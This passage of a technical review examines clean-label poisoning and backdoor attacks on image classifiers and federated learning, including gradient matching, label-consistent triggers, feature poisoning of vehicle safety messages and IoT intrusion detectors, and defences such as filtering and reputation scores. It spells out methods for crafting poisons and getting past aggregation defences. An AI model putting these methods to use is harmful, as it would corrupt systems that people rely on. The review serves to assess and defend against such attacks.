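The attack is much weaker when the whole network is trained. On CIFAR-10, a single poison failed because the early layers adapted, moving the poison's features back among those of its own class while the target's stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from different photographs and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of only 30 attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. Attacks on the airplanes that the model classified with the least confidence succeeded more often than attacks on random ones (70% against 53%).

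The blending also makes it harder to call the image clean. Where two photographs differ at a pixel by 80 grey levels (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), a 30% blend shifts that pixel by 24 levels, so an inspector might well see a faint image of the bird.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, worked with the gradients that drive training instead of the features. The simplest way to make a model call an otter a dog is to add the otter to the training data with the label "dog", so that training follows the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled picture. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter real pictures of dogs so that their gradients point the same way. The attacker minimises

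$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

with

$$g_{\text{target}} = \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_{\text{poison}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $F(x,\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The first gradient, $g_{\text{target}}$, comes from the otter image $x^t$ paired with the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, "dog". The second is the sum of the gradients from $P$ dog images $x_i$, each with a small alteration $\Delta_i$ and its true label $y_i$, which is also "dog". The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker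 keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes only the $\Delta_i$, which can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$.

If the victim then takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned dogs, the loss on the mislabelled otter changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle = -\eta\,\|g_{\text{target}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|\,(1-\mathcal{B})$$

This is negative whenever $\mathcal{B}$ is below 1, so training on the dog images also teaches the model to classify the otter as a dog. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients because their length varies too much during training for any fixed set of images to match it throughout. Their objective also covers every layer, which may be why early layers can't easily undo this attack, though they did undo feature collision.

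They prove that if the steps are short enough and the full training gradient, clean images included, keeps a positive cosine with $g_{\text{target}}$, the loss on the mislabelled otter falls at every step. They acknowledge that this alignment is a strong assumption. The attacker optimises the images for one set of parameters, while the victim model passes through many others during training, usually from a different random start. In their measurements, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was negative in a clean run. The theorem also guarantees only that the gradient on the otter shrinks to zero, which could happen before the model's prediction changes.

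On CIFAR-10, they altered 500 of the 50,000 images by up to 16 grey levels and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch. They tested ten targets with eight newly trained models each. The target was misclassified in 90% of runs, compared with 1.25% when they used the feature-collision objective in the same procedure. On ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of the images by at most eight levels and succeeded about 80% of the time.

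Data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training, is a partial defence. It lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker had not planned for it, but the rate was 91% when the attacker had. Filters that look for outliers among the training images did little better than guessing which were poisoned. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single sample has much influence, helped, but getting the success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by over 20 points.

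### Label-consistent triggers

A backdoor attacker can also keep the labels correct by putting the trigger only on images from the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that this hardly works by itself. Even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's training images, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The model can recognise a bird from its shape, so training does little to link a pattern in the corner to the label "bird".

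They therefore altered the images to make them harder for a model to recognise before adding the trigger. The better of their two methods uses adversarial perturbations, small changes that raise another model's loss on the image. The picture still looks like a bird to a person, but its shape is less useful to the model, so the model learns the trigger instead. Turner and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on the poisoned images during training, which was low with the trigger and stayed high without it.

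With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. The limit on the alteration corresponds to a typical change of 5.4 grey levels per pixel value ($300/\sqrt{3072}$, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values). However, the 75-image result used a clearly visible black-and-white corner pattern as the trigger and no augmentation. Augmentation made that trigger almost useless, though a redesigned one remained effective. With a fainter trigger, the attack needed about 300 images.

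Poisoning didn't noticeably change test accuracy, except when it covered every image of a class. The model then relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified every image of that class without the trigger, which any test would reveal.

Turner and colleagues also showed why an attacker might use clean labels. They trained a classifier on only 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank, by loss, a training set of 50,000 images that included 100 mislabelled backdoor images. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person checking those 300 images could easily spot the wrong labels.

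An attack may not need to make the images harder to recognise. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a trigger computed from a formula, without training a model or using the victim's data. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and changes of at most ten grey levels, the ASR reached 95.72% in the best case. This experiment also used centralised training.

### Success rates under common test conditions

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated several clean-label attacks under the original papers' conditions and then under a common set of conditions. One of the researchers, Tom Goldstein, also worked on *Poison Frogs!* and *Witches' Brew*.

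In the common tests on CIFAR-10, no pixel value could change by more than eight levels, and the researchers chose targets and classes at random. The table gives success rates. In the middle columns, only the last layer was trained on poisoned data, and the attacker either knew the network or had to guess it.

| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
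|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Label-consistent trigger | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

The two polytope attacks refine feature collision by surrounding the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The hidden trigger attack makes poisoned images that don't show the trigger but have features similar to those of images that do.

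Most of the rates in the last column are barely higher than they would be without an attack. A model that misclassifies 6% of images, with errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, predicts any particular wrong class about 0.7% of the time.

Several ordinary changes each greatly reduced the attacks' success rates. When the victim used the most common training algorithm with data augmentation, feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision to 7%, a serious weakness if the target is a physical object that a camera will photograph from many angles. Some of the original poisons were also too distorted to count as clean in practice. In one example, feature collision had blurred a cat beyond recognition.

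The benchmark may underestimate the label-consistent trigger, because the eight-level limit also applied to the trigger in the training images. Turner and colleagues had found that fainter triggers need more poisoned images, and the faintest they tried had an amplitude of 16 levels.

Gradient matching is the most successful of these attacks when the victim trains the whole network. Geiping and colleagues report slightly higher success rates on the same benchmark, from 30% to 41% depending on how many models the attacker prepares with. These rates are still far below 90%, largely because the limit on pixel changes is half as large and the victim may use a network the attacker didn't expect. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that success depends on the size of the dataset even when the poisoned percentage stays at 1%, so that percentage alone doesn't adequately describe an attack.

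### What federation changes

A client whose data contain altered dogs may fully learn the wrong label for the otter during local training, but the server then weakens the effect by averaging that client's model with several honest ones. Honest training also opposes the attack, as the negative cosine in Geiping and colleagues' clean run suggests, and it continues in every round that the poisoned client misses.

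However, the server sends every participant the current shared model, so a malicious client can prepare the images on the actual parameters and redo them as the parameters change. A centralised attacker has to prepare them on a substitute model, and they may not work on the victim's. Access to the shared model removes much of the uncertainty that made gradient matching unreliable in the benchmark.

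Clean labels give a dishonest client little advantage because the server does not inspect local data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues consider dirty-label poisoning easier to detect because the labels visibly don't match the data, but only someone who can see both can notice the mismatch. Filters like those of Turner and colleagues would have to run on the client's device, where a dishonest client can switch them off.

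Federation therefore mostly helps attackers who don't need clean labels. An outsider who slips altered photographs into an honest client's collection needs clean labels, but can't see the shared model or choose when the client trains on the photographs. An attacker could instead join as one client to obtain the model, then tamper with another client's data. This seems to be the most realistic case for a clean-label attack in federated learning.

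Like Tolpegin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that clean rounds undo earlier poisoning. Poisoning the last 60 of 200 rounds therefore did more damage than poisoning the first 120. An attacker could also start too late, because the poison usually took several rounds to have an effect. These runs used wrong labels, and the server received updates from the malicious clients far more often than expected from their 10% share of the population. A clean-label attack should also fade once the poisoning stops, perhaps faster because its influence on the target is indirect.

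### Gradient matching by one client of ten

*Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning for IoT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) applied gradient matching to federated learning. The experiments use only the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no sensor readings or network traffic, despite the reference to IoT in the title.

According to Yang and colleagues' accepted manuscript, ten clients, one of them malicious, hold IID data, and the server picks five at random each round. The malicious client behaves honestly until the model has nearly converged, at about round 80 of 100. It then alters some of its images by up to 16 grey levels so that their gradients match the target's, and trains on them together with its clean data. Its training objective also penalizes distance from the shared model, so that its update doesn't stand out.

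The penalty makes this partly model poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show what an outsider could do by tampering with an honest client's photographs.

Yang and colleagues ran the attack ten times, each with a different target image, and report that it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.2 points from 95%, so an operator monitoring accuracy would have no reason for suspicion. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% (the lower 95% confidence limit, $0.05^{1/10}$). Even 74% would be much higher than the rate gradient matching achieved in the centralised benchmark. The larger pixel limit, the attacker's access to the current model and the choice of targets could each explain part of the difference.

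The amount of poison is unclear. The abstract puts it at 1% of the data, but the manuscript elsewhere has 1% of the client's "target data set" and 5% of its local data. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are split evenly, each client has 5,000, including about 500 of each class. The 1% could then mean any of the following:

| Meaning of "1%" | Poisoned images | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|
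| Of the client's images in one class | 5 | 0.01% |
| Of all the client's images | 50 | 0.1% |
| Of all clients' images | 500 | 1% |

The last reading matches Geiping and colleagues' poisoning budget, but the client would have to alter every image it has of the class. Under the first reading, the attack would need only a hundredth as many poisoned images, and a result of 100% with five images would be remarkable.

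The main results table adds to the confusion:

| Proportion poisoned | Rounds | Local passes per round | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 250 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 800 | 10 | 100% |

The proportions must be fractions rather than percentages, since 0.01% of 5,000 images would be half an image. In that case, the attack with 1% poison took 800 rounds, eight times as long as the training run the manuscript describes. If the poisoning began at round 80, the malicious client would have taken part in about 360 poisoned rounds, compared with about ten in the 100-round version. If the attacker needs that many rounds, a claim that 1% poison is enough is much weaker.

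The same table compares the attack with feature collision, which has an ASR of 33% in one row and 2% in the other three. The comparison is unusable because the table lists the numbers of local passes for feature collision as "39.193" and strings of ones, though feature collision may well perform this badly when a whole network is trained.

The manuscript has other errors. Its formula for the poison takes the cosine of two losses instead of two gradients. A loss is a single positive number, so this cosine would always be 1 and there would be nothing to optimise. Yang and colleagues describe the method as matching gradients, so they probably left out the gradient symbols. They also say they trained ResNet-18, but their table describes a small network for 28-by-28 greyscale images, which fits MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not CIFAR-10.

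The evidence on robust aggregation is weaker still. Yang and colleagues report that the attack succeeds against Krum and three other rules, with an ASR of 100% each time. However, the columns in the table for this test are misaligned, so accuracy on ordinary images appears to be 5% or 10%. Once realigned, the table has no accuracy figures and lists a different poisoned proportion for each rule. Its entries for poisoned proportion, rounds, local passes and ASR are identical, row by row, to the main results table, so it may be a copy of those results with new row names.

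The claim is plausible, at least for Krum. With IID data and a penalty on distance, the malicious update could look much like the four honest ones. Krum adopts a single update, so if it couldn't distinguish them, it would pick the malicious one about a fifth of the time and apply it without averaging it with the others. This argument rests on how Krum works, though, and the manuscript contains no usable measurement of the effect.

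Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already explained in 2018 why an attack works better near convergence, though Yang and colleagues call their timing unprecedented. Yang and colleagues also report no run without the distance penalty and none that poisons from the first round, so their results don't show how much the penalty or the timing contributed.

### Checking the similarity figures

To show that the poisoned images look normal, the manuscript gives an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of over 60 decibels and a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.93. PSNR expresses the typical change in an image on a logarithmic scale. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in grey levels, then

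$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{255}{10^{\text{PSNR}/20}}$$

At 60 dB, $r$ is 255/1000, or about a quarter of one grey level. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so roughly one value in 15 would change by one level and the rest would stay the same.

| PSNR | Typical change in grey levels | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 0.26 | Manuscript, text |
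| 33.5 dB | 5.4 | Turner and colleagues' limit, converted |
| 30 dB | 8.1 | Published abstract |
| 24 dB | 16 | Every value changed by the full allowance |
| 0.7 dB | 235 | Manuscript, similarity table |

An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 16 levels would be unlikely to change it by only a quarter of a level, because larger changes generally make poisoning more effective.

The SSIM figure gives a second check. SSIM compares small patches of two images, $x$ and $y$, and equals 1 if they are identical. For one patch it can be written as

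$$\text{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{(\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{x-y}^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, and $\sigma_{x-y}^2$ the variance of the difference between the patches. The usual constants are $C_1 = 6.5$ and $C_2 = 58.5$. At 60 dB the mean squared change is only 0.065, a hundredth of $C_1$, so the SSIM of the whole image cannot be lower than about 0.99, whatever the picture shows. The two averages could both be right only if most poisons were almost untouched and a few badly damaged.

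The figures are consistent at 30 dB, where the typical change is about eight levels, half the allowance, and a patch whose brightness has a standard deviation of about 20 levels would have an SSIM of 0.93. The abstract published in *Expert Systems* gives "over 30 dB" with the same SSIM, so the 60 dB figure was probably a mistake that Yang and colleagues corrected. The published abstract still includes the claims about 1% of the data and about bypassing robust aggregation.

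The manuscript's similarity table matches neither version. It gives the poisoned images a PSNR of 0.7 and an SSIM of 0.6, but a PSNR of 0.7 dB would mean an error almost as large as the difference between an all-black and an all-white image. It gives the original images 0.9 on both measures, although an image compared with itself has an SSIM of 1 and an infinite PSNR.

A typical change of eight levels would be hard to see in most photographs, so the poisons may well pass a casual inspection. The experiment is stronger evidence that gradient matching can work in a federated setting than that it achieves a particular success rate or needs a particular amount of poison.

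### Triggers spread over the whole image

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, describe a more recent federated attack that uses a trigger but keeps the labels unchanged. The trigger is a faint pattern spread over the entire image instead of a patch in one corner. They train a separate pattern for each class on images of that class. The pattern picks up features typical of the class, so adding the "airplane" pattern to a picture of a car should make the model classify it as an airplane.

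Several compromised clients merge their patterns in every round, so the combined pattern reflects more data than any one of them holds. The clients control their own local training throughout, and the attacker has to add the pattern to the input when the model is in use. This attacker is more powerful than the one Yang and colleagues studied, which controlled a single client and did not alter the target image.

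Hao and colleagues report that their attack got past defences that stopped patch-based backdoors. Limiting the change to each pixel avoids the abrupt edges that make a patch conspicuous, although a server that receives only updates wouldn't detect those edges. They also argue that leaving the labels unchanged does little harm to accuracy on the target class.

The paper's headline figure is an attack success rate (ASR) of 77.39% for a "zero-shot" attack, which transfers an existing trigger. If the model receiving the trigger has never trained on poisoned data, the figure measures how well the trigger works as an adversarial example, not the effect of poisoning. A pattern that makes a clean model classify many different images as "airplane" would still work if malicious clients were removed from training. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to report how often the same pattern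 causes misclassification in a model trained only by honest clients.

### The dispute over success rates

Liu and colleagues write that clean-label attacks typically fail to reach a high ASR because the features they add are not distinct enough for the model to learn. Their own attack, PoiCGAN, avoids this problem by changing the labels too. *FFCBA*, which presents a new clean-label backdoor, likewise says that earlier ones struggle to achieve stable performance. The ASRs of 100% in Yang and colleagues' work and 95.72% in *Checkerboard* seem to contradict these claims. Both groups of researchers making the claims were introducing new attacks, which gave them some incentive to find the older ones weak.

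Some of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. The success rate of an attack on a single image is the share of attempts that succeed, while for a backdoor it is a share of test images.

| Attack | Training | Poisoned images | Success means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Centralised, last layer only | 1 | One image misread | 100% |
| Feature collision with blending | Centralised, whole network | 50 | One image misread | About 60% |
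| Gradient matching | Centralised, from scratch | 500 | One image misread | 90% |
| Gradient matching, common benchmark | Centralised, from scratch | 500 | One image misread | 26–41% |
| Trigger on hard-to-recognise images | Centralised, from scratch | 75 | Any triggered image misread | Over 50% for half the classes |
| *Checkerboard* trigger | Centralised | 20 | Any triggered image misread | Up to 95.72% |
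| Gradient matching by one client | Federated, near convergence | 5, 50 or 500 | One image misread | 100% of ten |

Liu and colleagues' explanation fits the older backdoors well. Turner and colleagues found essentially the same thing when they added a trigger to correctly labelled images and the model ignored it. But later attacks have at least partly overcome this difficulty, and *Checkerboard* did so with very few images. The explanation now looks out of date as a general statement about clean-label backdoors in centralised training.

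The sceptical view has more support when the attack targets a single unaltered image. In the common benchmark, when the whole network was trained from scratch, the best method succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts and the others almost never did. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of attempts, but only when the attacker knew the network and only the last layer was trained. An attacker who knows the network and can alter the training images more heavily does much better, and a malicious client in federated learning always knows the network.

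Averaging has the opposite effect, but no experiment here measures how strong it is. Measuring it would require testing the same poisoned images in a pooled dataset and in one client's share of that dataset, ideally alongside a dirty-label attack of the same size. Until someone runs that comparison, the high federated success rates are best read as results for an attacker who also controls the client's training.

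## Experiments on sensor, vehicle and network data

Most poisoning experiments use photographs, including some in papers with "IoT" in the title, so it isn't obvious that their results apply to sensor readings and traffic records. Very few people could check whether 22 numbers from a passing car, or a few hundred network packets, are correctly labelled "normal", whereas anyone can check whether a photograph labelled "dog" shows a dog.

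### Labels nobody can check by eye

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines clean-label changes as ones that human evaluation does not easily detect. That definition works for photographs but excludes very little in sensor data, where a person would overlook almost any change. Wrong labels are also harder to notice in sensor data, because a person cannot see that the label and the data don't match, as they could with a photograph.

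Labels for sensor data also tend to come from a rule or a device instead of a person. A maintenance dataset may label a reading "failure imminent" because the engine broke down 20 flights later, and an intrusion detector may treat all traffic as normal unless it triggers an alarm. An attacker who can influence the rule's inputs doesn't need to change the label directly.

Sensor readings and network traffic have to obey physical or protocol limits. A car that reports a steady 15 metres per second should move 15 metres in the next second, and a network packet has to follow its protocol or the receiver will discard it. These limits restrict the attacker and let a program check samples that a person cannot.

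A "clean" label on such data can therefore mean either that the labelling procedure would give the altered sample the same label again or that the label is true. An attack can meet only the first condition, or neither.

### Overwritten vehicle safety messages

Connected cars broadcast short safety messages about their position and movement so that other cars can avoid them. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, trained a classifier to separate benign messages from malicious ones, using the VeReMi extension data, a public dataset on misbehaviour in vehicle networks. They represented each message by up to 22 features, which describe the car's movement, its consistency over time and its plausibility given what neighbouring cars observe. The classifier is a small neural network with about 7,100 parameters.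 Cars that can reach each other average their models without a central server.

At each compromised car, the attacker takes 10% of the benign samples and overwrites their most influential features with values higher than those of 99% of malicious samples, but keeps the label "benign". As the number of compromised cars grew, the attack succeeded much more often, while clean accuracy stayed nearly constant. Sagduyu and colleagues chose the number of overwritten features to maximise the attack's success, so their results are probably close to the highest success rate this attack can reach.

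A rough count explains both results. Suppose the dataset has equal numbers of benign and malicious messages, a fraction $a$ of the cars is compromised, and each of those poisons a fraction $\epsilon$ of its benign samples. Averaging then works roughly like training on everyone's data together. The poisoned samples number $a\epsilon$ for every benign message. If the overwritten values sit at quantile $q$ of the malicious data, at most $1-q$ of the malicious messages are that extreme in any one chosen feature. A classifier that fits its data will call the pattern benign if

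$$a\,\epsilon > 1 - q$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.99$, this happens when more than 10% of the cars are compromised. The real threshold should be lower when the attacker overwrites several features, because few malicious messages are extreme in all of them.

Clean accuracy holds for the same reason. Only about 1% of malicious messages are this extreme in one feature, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. The other 99% look different from the poisoned samples, and the classifier still recognises them.

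So the attack does not make the detector miss malicious messages in general. Sagduyu and colleagues measured success on malicious test messages in which they had overwritten the same features with the same values. The attack is a backdoor, because a fixed set of values that causes the error is a trigger in the usual sense, although they describe the test as having no explicit trigger. An attacker on the road would have to send messages that produce those values, which may be difficult for the plausibility features because the receiving car calculates them from its neighbours' observations.

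### Whether the altered messages are still benign

In this dataset, "benign" means physically consistent, and "malicious" means falsified or inconsistent. An altered sample may well no longer fit its label. In an invented example, a car moves 15 metres in a second and reports a speed of 15 metres per second. If the attacker changes the speed to 60 but not the positions, the two no longer match, and a program that compares speed with distance would reject the label. If the attacker changes a plausibility score instead, the message may still be consistent, but the stored score no longer matches it, and recalculating the score would expose the change.

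Sagduyu and colleagues propose a defence that relabels suspicious samples as malicious. This improves the training data only if "malicious" is more accurate than the original label. In the gradient-matching image attacks, the altered dog images are still correctly labelled as dogs, so relabelling them would introduce errors.

This attack is more accurately called feature poisoning than clean-label poisoning, because many of the altered samples are mislabelled by the dataset's own definition. It is clean-label only in the narrow sense that the attacker leaves the label field alone, although a person reading the numbers would probably not object to the labels. Its success is therefore little evidence of how well attacks that keep the label true would work.

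### Five suspicion scores

The defence looks for benign-labelled samples that resemble malicious ones. It gives each sample five scores and adds them with fixed weights.

| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How much closer the sample is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one | 1.75 |
| Tail | How many of its features reach the extreme values of malicious messages | 1.25 |
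| Duplicates | How many nearly identical samples also have the label "benign" | 0.75 |
| Loss | How badly a model's prediction fits the label "benign" | 0.5 |
| Neighbours | The share of its 11 nearest neighbours with the label "malicious" | 0.5 |

The duplicates score relies on this attack writing the same values into every poisoned sample. The defence flags samples whose total score is at least 2.25 standard deviations above the average, relabels the highest-scoring ones as malicious up to a set limit, and may delete others. In the experiments, it kept attack success low without reducing clean accuracy.

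The published formula adds scores on very different scales. The neighbours score contributes at most 0.5, while the distance score has no upper limit, so distance probably determines the result in most cases unless the software rescales the scores first.

The defence also flags some benign samples. If the totals followed a normal distribution, about 1.2% of the benign samples on a clean node would exceed the threshold. These would be the most unusual messages, such as those from a car that brakes very hard. Relabelling them could cause the classifier to misclassify genuine emergency-braking messages, and clean accuracy would barely fall because such messages are rare.

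A more basic problem is that each node runs the defence on its own data before training. Sagduyu and colleagues attribute the poisoning to compromised nodes, so the low attack success depends on compromised cars cleaning their own data. An attacker who controls a car's training software can skip this step. Running it on honest cars does not help, since their data are already clean and the poison reaches them through the averaged model.

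The defence would help if the attacker could change a car's stored data but not its training program, for instance because secure hardware runs the program. It would also help if the poisoned samples came from outside the car. Neither case fits this attack perfectly, because an outsider cannot easily set exact feature values, and an attacker who can rank the features and read the malicious samples may well have access to the training program too.

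### The attack-defence game

Sagduyu and colleagues also analyse attack and defence as a game. The attacker chooses whether to attack a fixed number of nodes, and the defender chooses whether to run the defence. Let $r_A$ be the attack success rate without the defence and $r_D$ the rate with it, and let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the costs of attacking and defending. The attacker's payoff is the success rate minus the cost of attacking. The defender's loss is the success rate plus the cost of any defence.

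The values $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.1$, $c_A = 0.3$ and $c_D = 0.14$ are invented. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | −0.24, −0.20 | −0.14, 0 |
| No defence | −0.80, +0.50 | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable. If the defender runs the defence, attacking doesn't pay. Without attacks, the defender saves money by dropping the defence, which makes attacking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

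$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.14}{0.7} = 20\%, \qquad P(\text{defend}) = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

The defender then expects to lose 0.16 either with the defence ($0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.14$) or without it ($0.2 \times 0.8$), and the attacker expects to gain nothing.

With other costs, the equilibrium is simpler. If attacking costs more than 0.8, the attacker never attacks. If attacking costs less than 0.1, the attacker attacks even against the defence, and the defender still runs the defence as long as it costs less than 0.7.

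Sagduyu and colleagues correctly conclude that the defence moves the system towards equilibria with fewer attacks. However, attacks stop completely only when the attack cost reaches $r_A$, the success rate without the defence. A better defence doesn't change this threshold, because in this game a defender who expects no attack switches the defence off. A car maker could do better by announcing that the defence always runs. With the invented numbers, the attacker would then stay away and the defender would lose 0.14 instead of 0.16.

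The attacker in the game also can't adapt to the defence, because the only options are this attack or none. This makes $r_D$ the success rate of an attacker who ignores the defence. A real attacker might change the attack, which would raise $r_D$ and make the defence less valuable than the game implies.

### Attack traffic presumed normal

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) studies a system in which each home has a security gateway that learns how every type of device normally communicates. The gateways are the clients. They combine their models by federated averaging and raise an alarm when a device's packets don't fit the model. Nobody labels the traffic, so a gateway trains on whatever its devices send, except traffic that the current model already flags.

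The attacker controls some of the devices but none of the gateways. The infected devices mix small amounts of attack traffic into their ordinary traffic, and the gateways learn it as normal behaviour. The attack traffic came from Mirai, malware that turns household devices into a network for attacking websites. The attacker does not disguise this traffic, and it still works as an attack.

These labels are false, but they are "clean" in the first sense because the labelling procedure accepts the samples. The attack is also more practical than most poisoning with false labels, since the attacker needs to control only cheap, badly secured devices, not the gateway.

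Nguyen and colleagues used recordings from 46 devices. They first increased the injected traffic until the existing detector detected it, at an average of 37% of the volume of normal traffic. They then simulated 100 gateways with data from a weather station. The final model accepted all the attack traffic when injected traffic was at 35% and 20 of the gateways had infected devices behind them. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% of gateways or fewer had infected devices behind them.

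They also tested two kinds of defence with 25 of the 100 gateways affected. Sorting the models into two clusters and discarding the smaller one removed the poisoned models when injected traffic was at 30% but not at 20%. Clipping the updates and adding noise did not stop the attack either, and at the highest noise level the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of normal traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the model accepted 100% of the attack traffic and 100% of normal traffic. These headline figures don't fully show that the attack was targeted, because a detector that never raised an alarm would get the same scores. To show that the backdoor was selective, they would also have had to test the poisoned model on malware that the infected devices had not injected. A disabled detector may be just as useful to the attacker, but an operator could easily discover it by replaying any known attack.

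Nguyen and colleagues suggest that gateways filter their own training data. This makes sense here because the attacker controls only the devices behind the gateway, not the gateway itself. Local filtering is much less suitable when the car that should clean the data may itself be compromised.

### Filtering at the client and scoring at the server

*FLIFRA* (Anley, Genovese and colleagues, 2025) combines a local filter with a check at the server. Each client runs an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags samples that a few splits separate from the rest. The client discards the flagged samples before training. The server keeps a reputation score for each client, lowers it when the client's updates are far from the median update, and ignores clients whose score is too low.

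They tested this on three network traffic datasets with 10% to 40% of clients poisoned. The table gives F1 scores with 40% of clients poisoned. F1 combines the share of intrusions found with the share of alarms that are correct. WeiDetect, an earlier method, filters updates using trusted validation data.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Reputation only | Reputation and local filter | WeiDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
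| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 90.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 89.9% | 92.9% | 93.3% |

The reputation scores account for most of the improvement over FedAvg, and the local filter adds another 2.6 to 3.5 points. That extra gain is doubtful in practice because the algorithm relies on every client to run the filter, while Anley and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the compromised clients and can upload any update. Such an attacker could skip the filter, leaving only the server's part of the defense intact.

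They also assume that the attacker wants to plant a hidden backdoor, but they report no attack success rate, so the experiment shows only that the method limits general damage. The filter could make some targeted attacks easier, because it discards a fixed share of the data, starting with the most unusual samples, whether or not they are poisoned. Those samples are likely to include rare intrusions. In UNSW-NB15, which has rare classes such as worms, a filter that removes 5% of the data could remove most of one of these classes without much effect on the average score.

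### Feature poisoning with a doubtful success rate

In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of data poisoning on two network-traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW. One of ten clients flipped labels, altered the most influential feature, or trained on samples from a generative network called VagueGAN. They conclude that the server can easily detect label flipping and generated data, while feature poisoning is effective and hard to notice. If true, this would be important evidence that attacks can work without changing labels. The table gives some of their results.

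| Attack and dataset | Share of the client's data poisoned | Accuracy | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIC | 1% | 4.28% | 95.64% |
| | 3% | 96.80% | 3.29% |
| | 5% | 77.39% | 22.92% |
| | 10% | 3.20% | 96.70% |
| | 25% | 92.04% | 7.97% |
| Feature poisoning, CIC | 1% | 96.42% | 96.28% |
| | 4% | 86.11% | 86.16% |
| | 20% | 74.27% | 77.63% |
| | 25% | 96.80% | 96.71% |
| Feature poisoning, UNSW | 20% | 46.82% | 48.24% |

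For label flipping, accuracy and ASR always add up to about 100%. Nowroozi and colleagues computed the ASR by flipping all the test labels and measuring accuracy again. With two classes, only the answers that were wrong before the flip now count as right, so this ASR is just the error rate.

For feature poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) almost equals the accuracy. The researchers changed the influential feature in the test data, giving each class the other's average value. If they then measured accuracy, as they did for label flipping, a high "ASR" means that the model still classified the altered samples correctly and the attack had almost no effect. Otherwise, the model got 96% of ordinary samples right and 96% of altered ones wrong, and the two figures also happened to match at 86% and at roughly 47%, which seems very unlikely.

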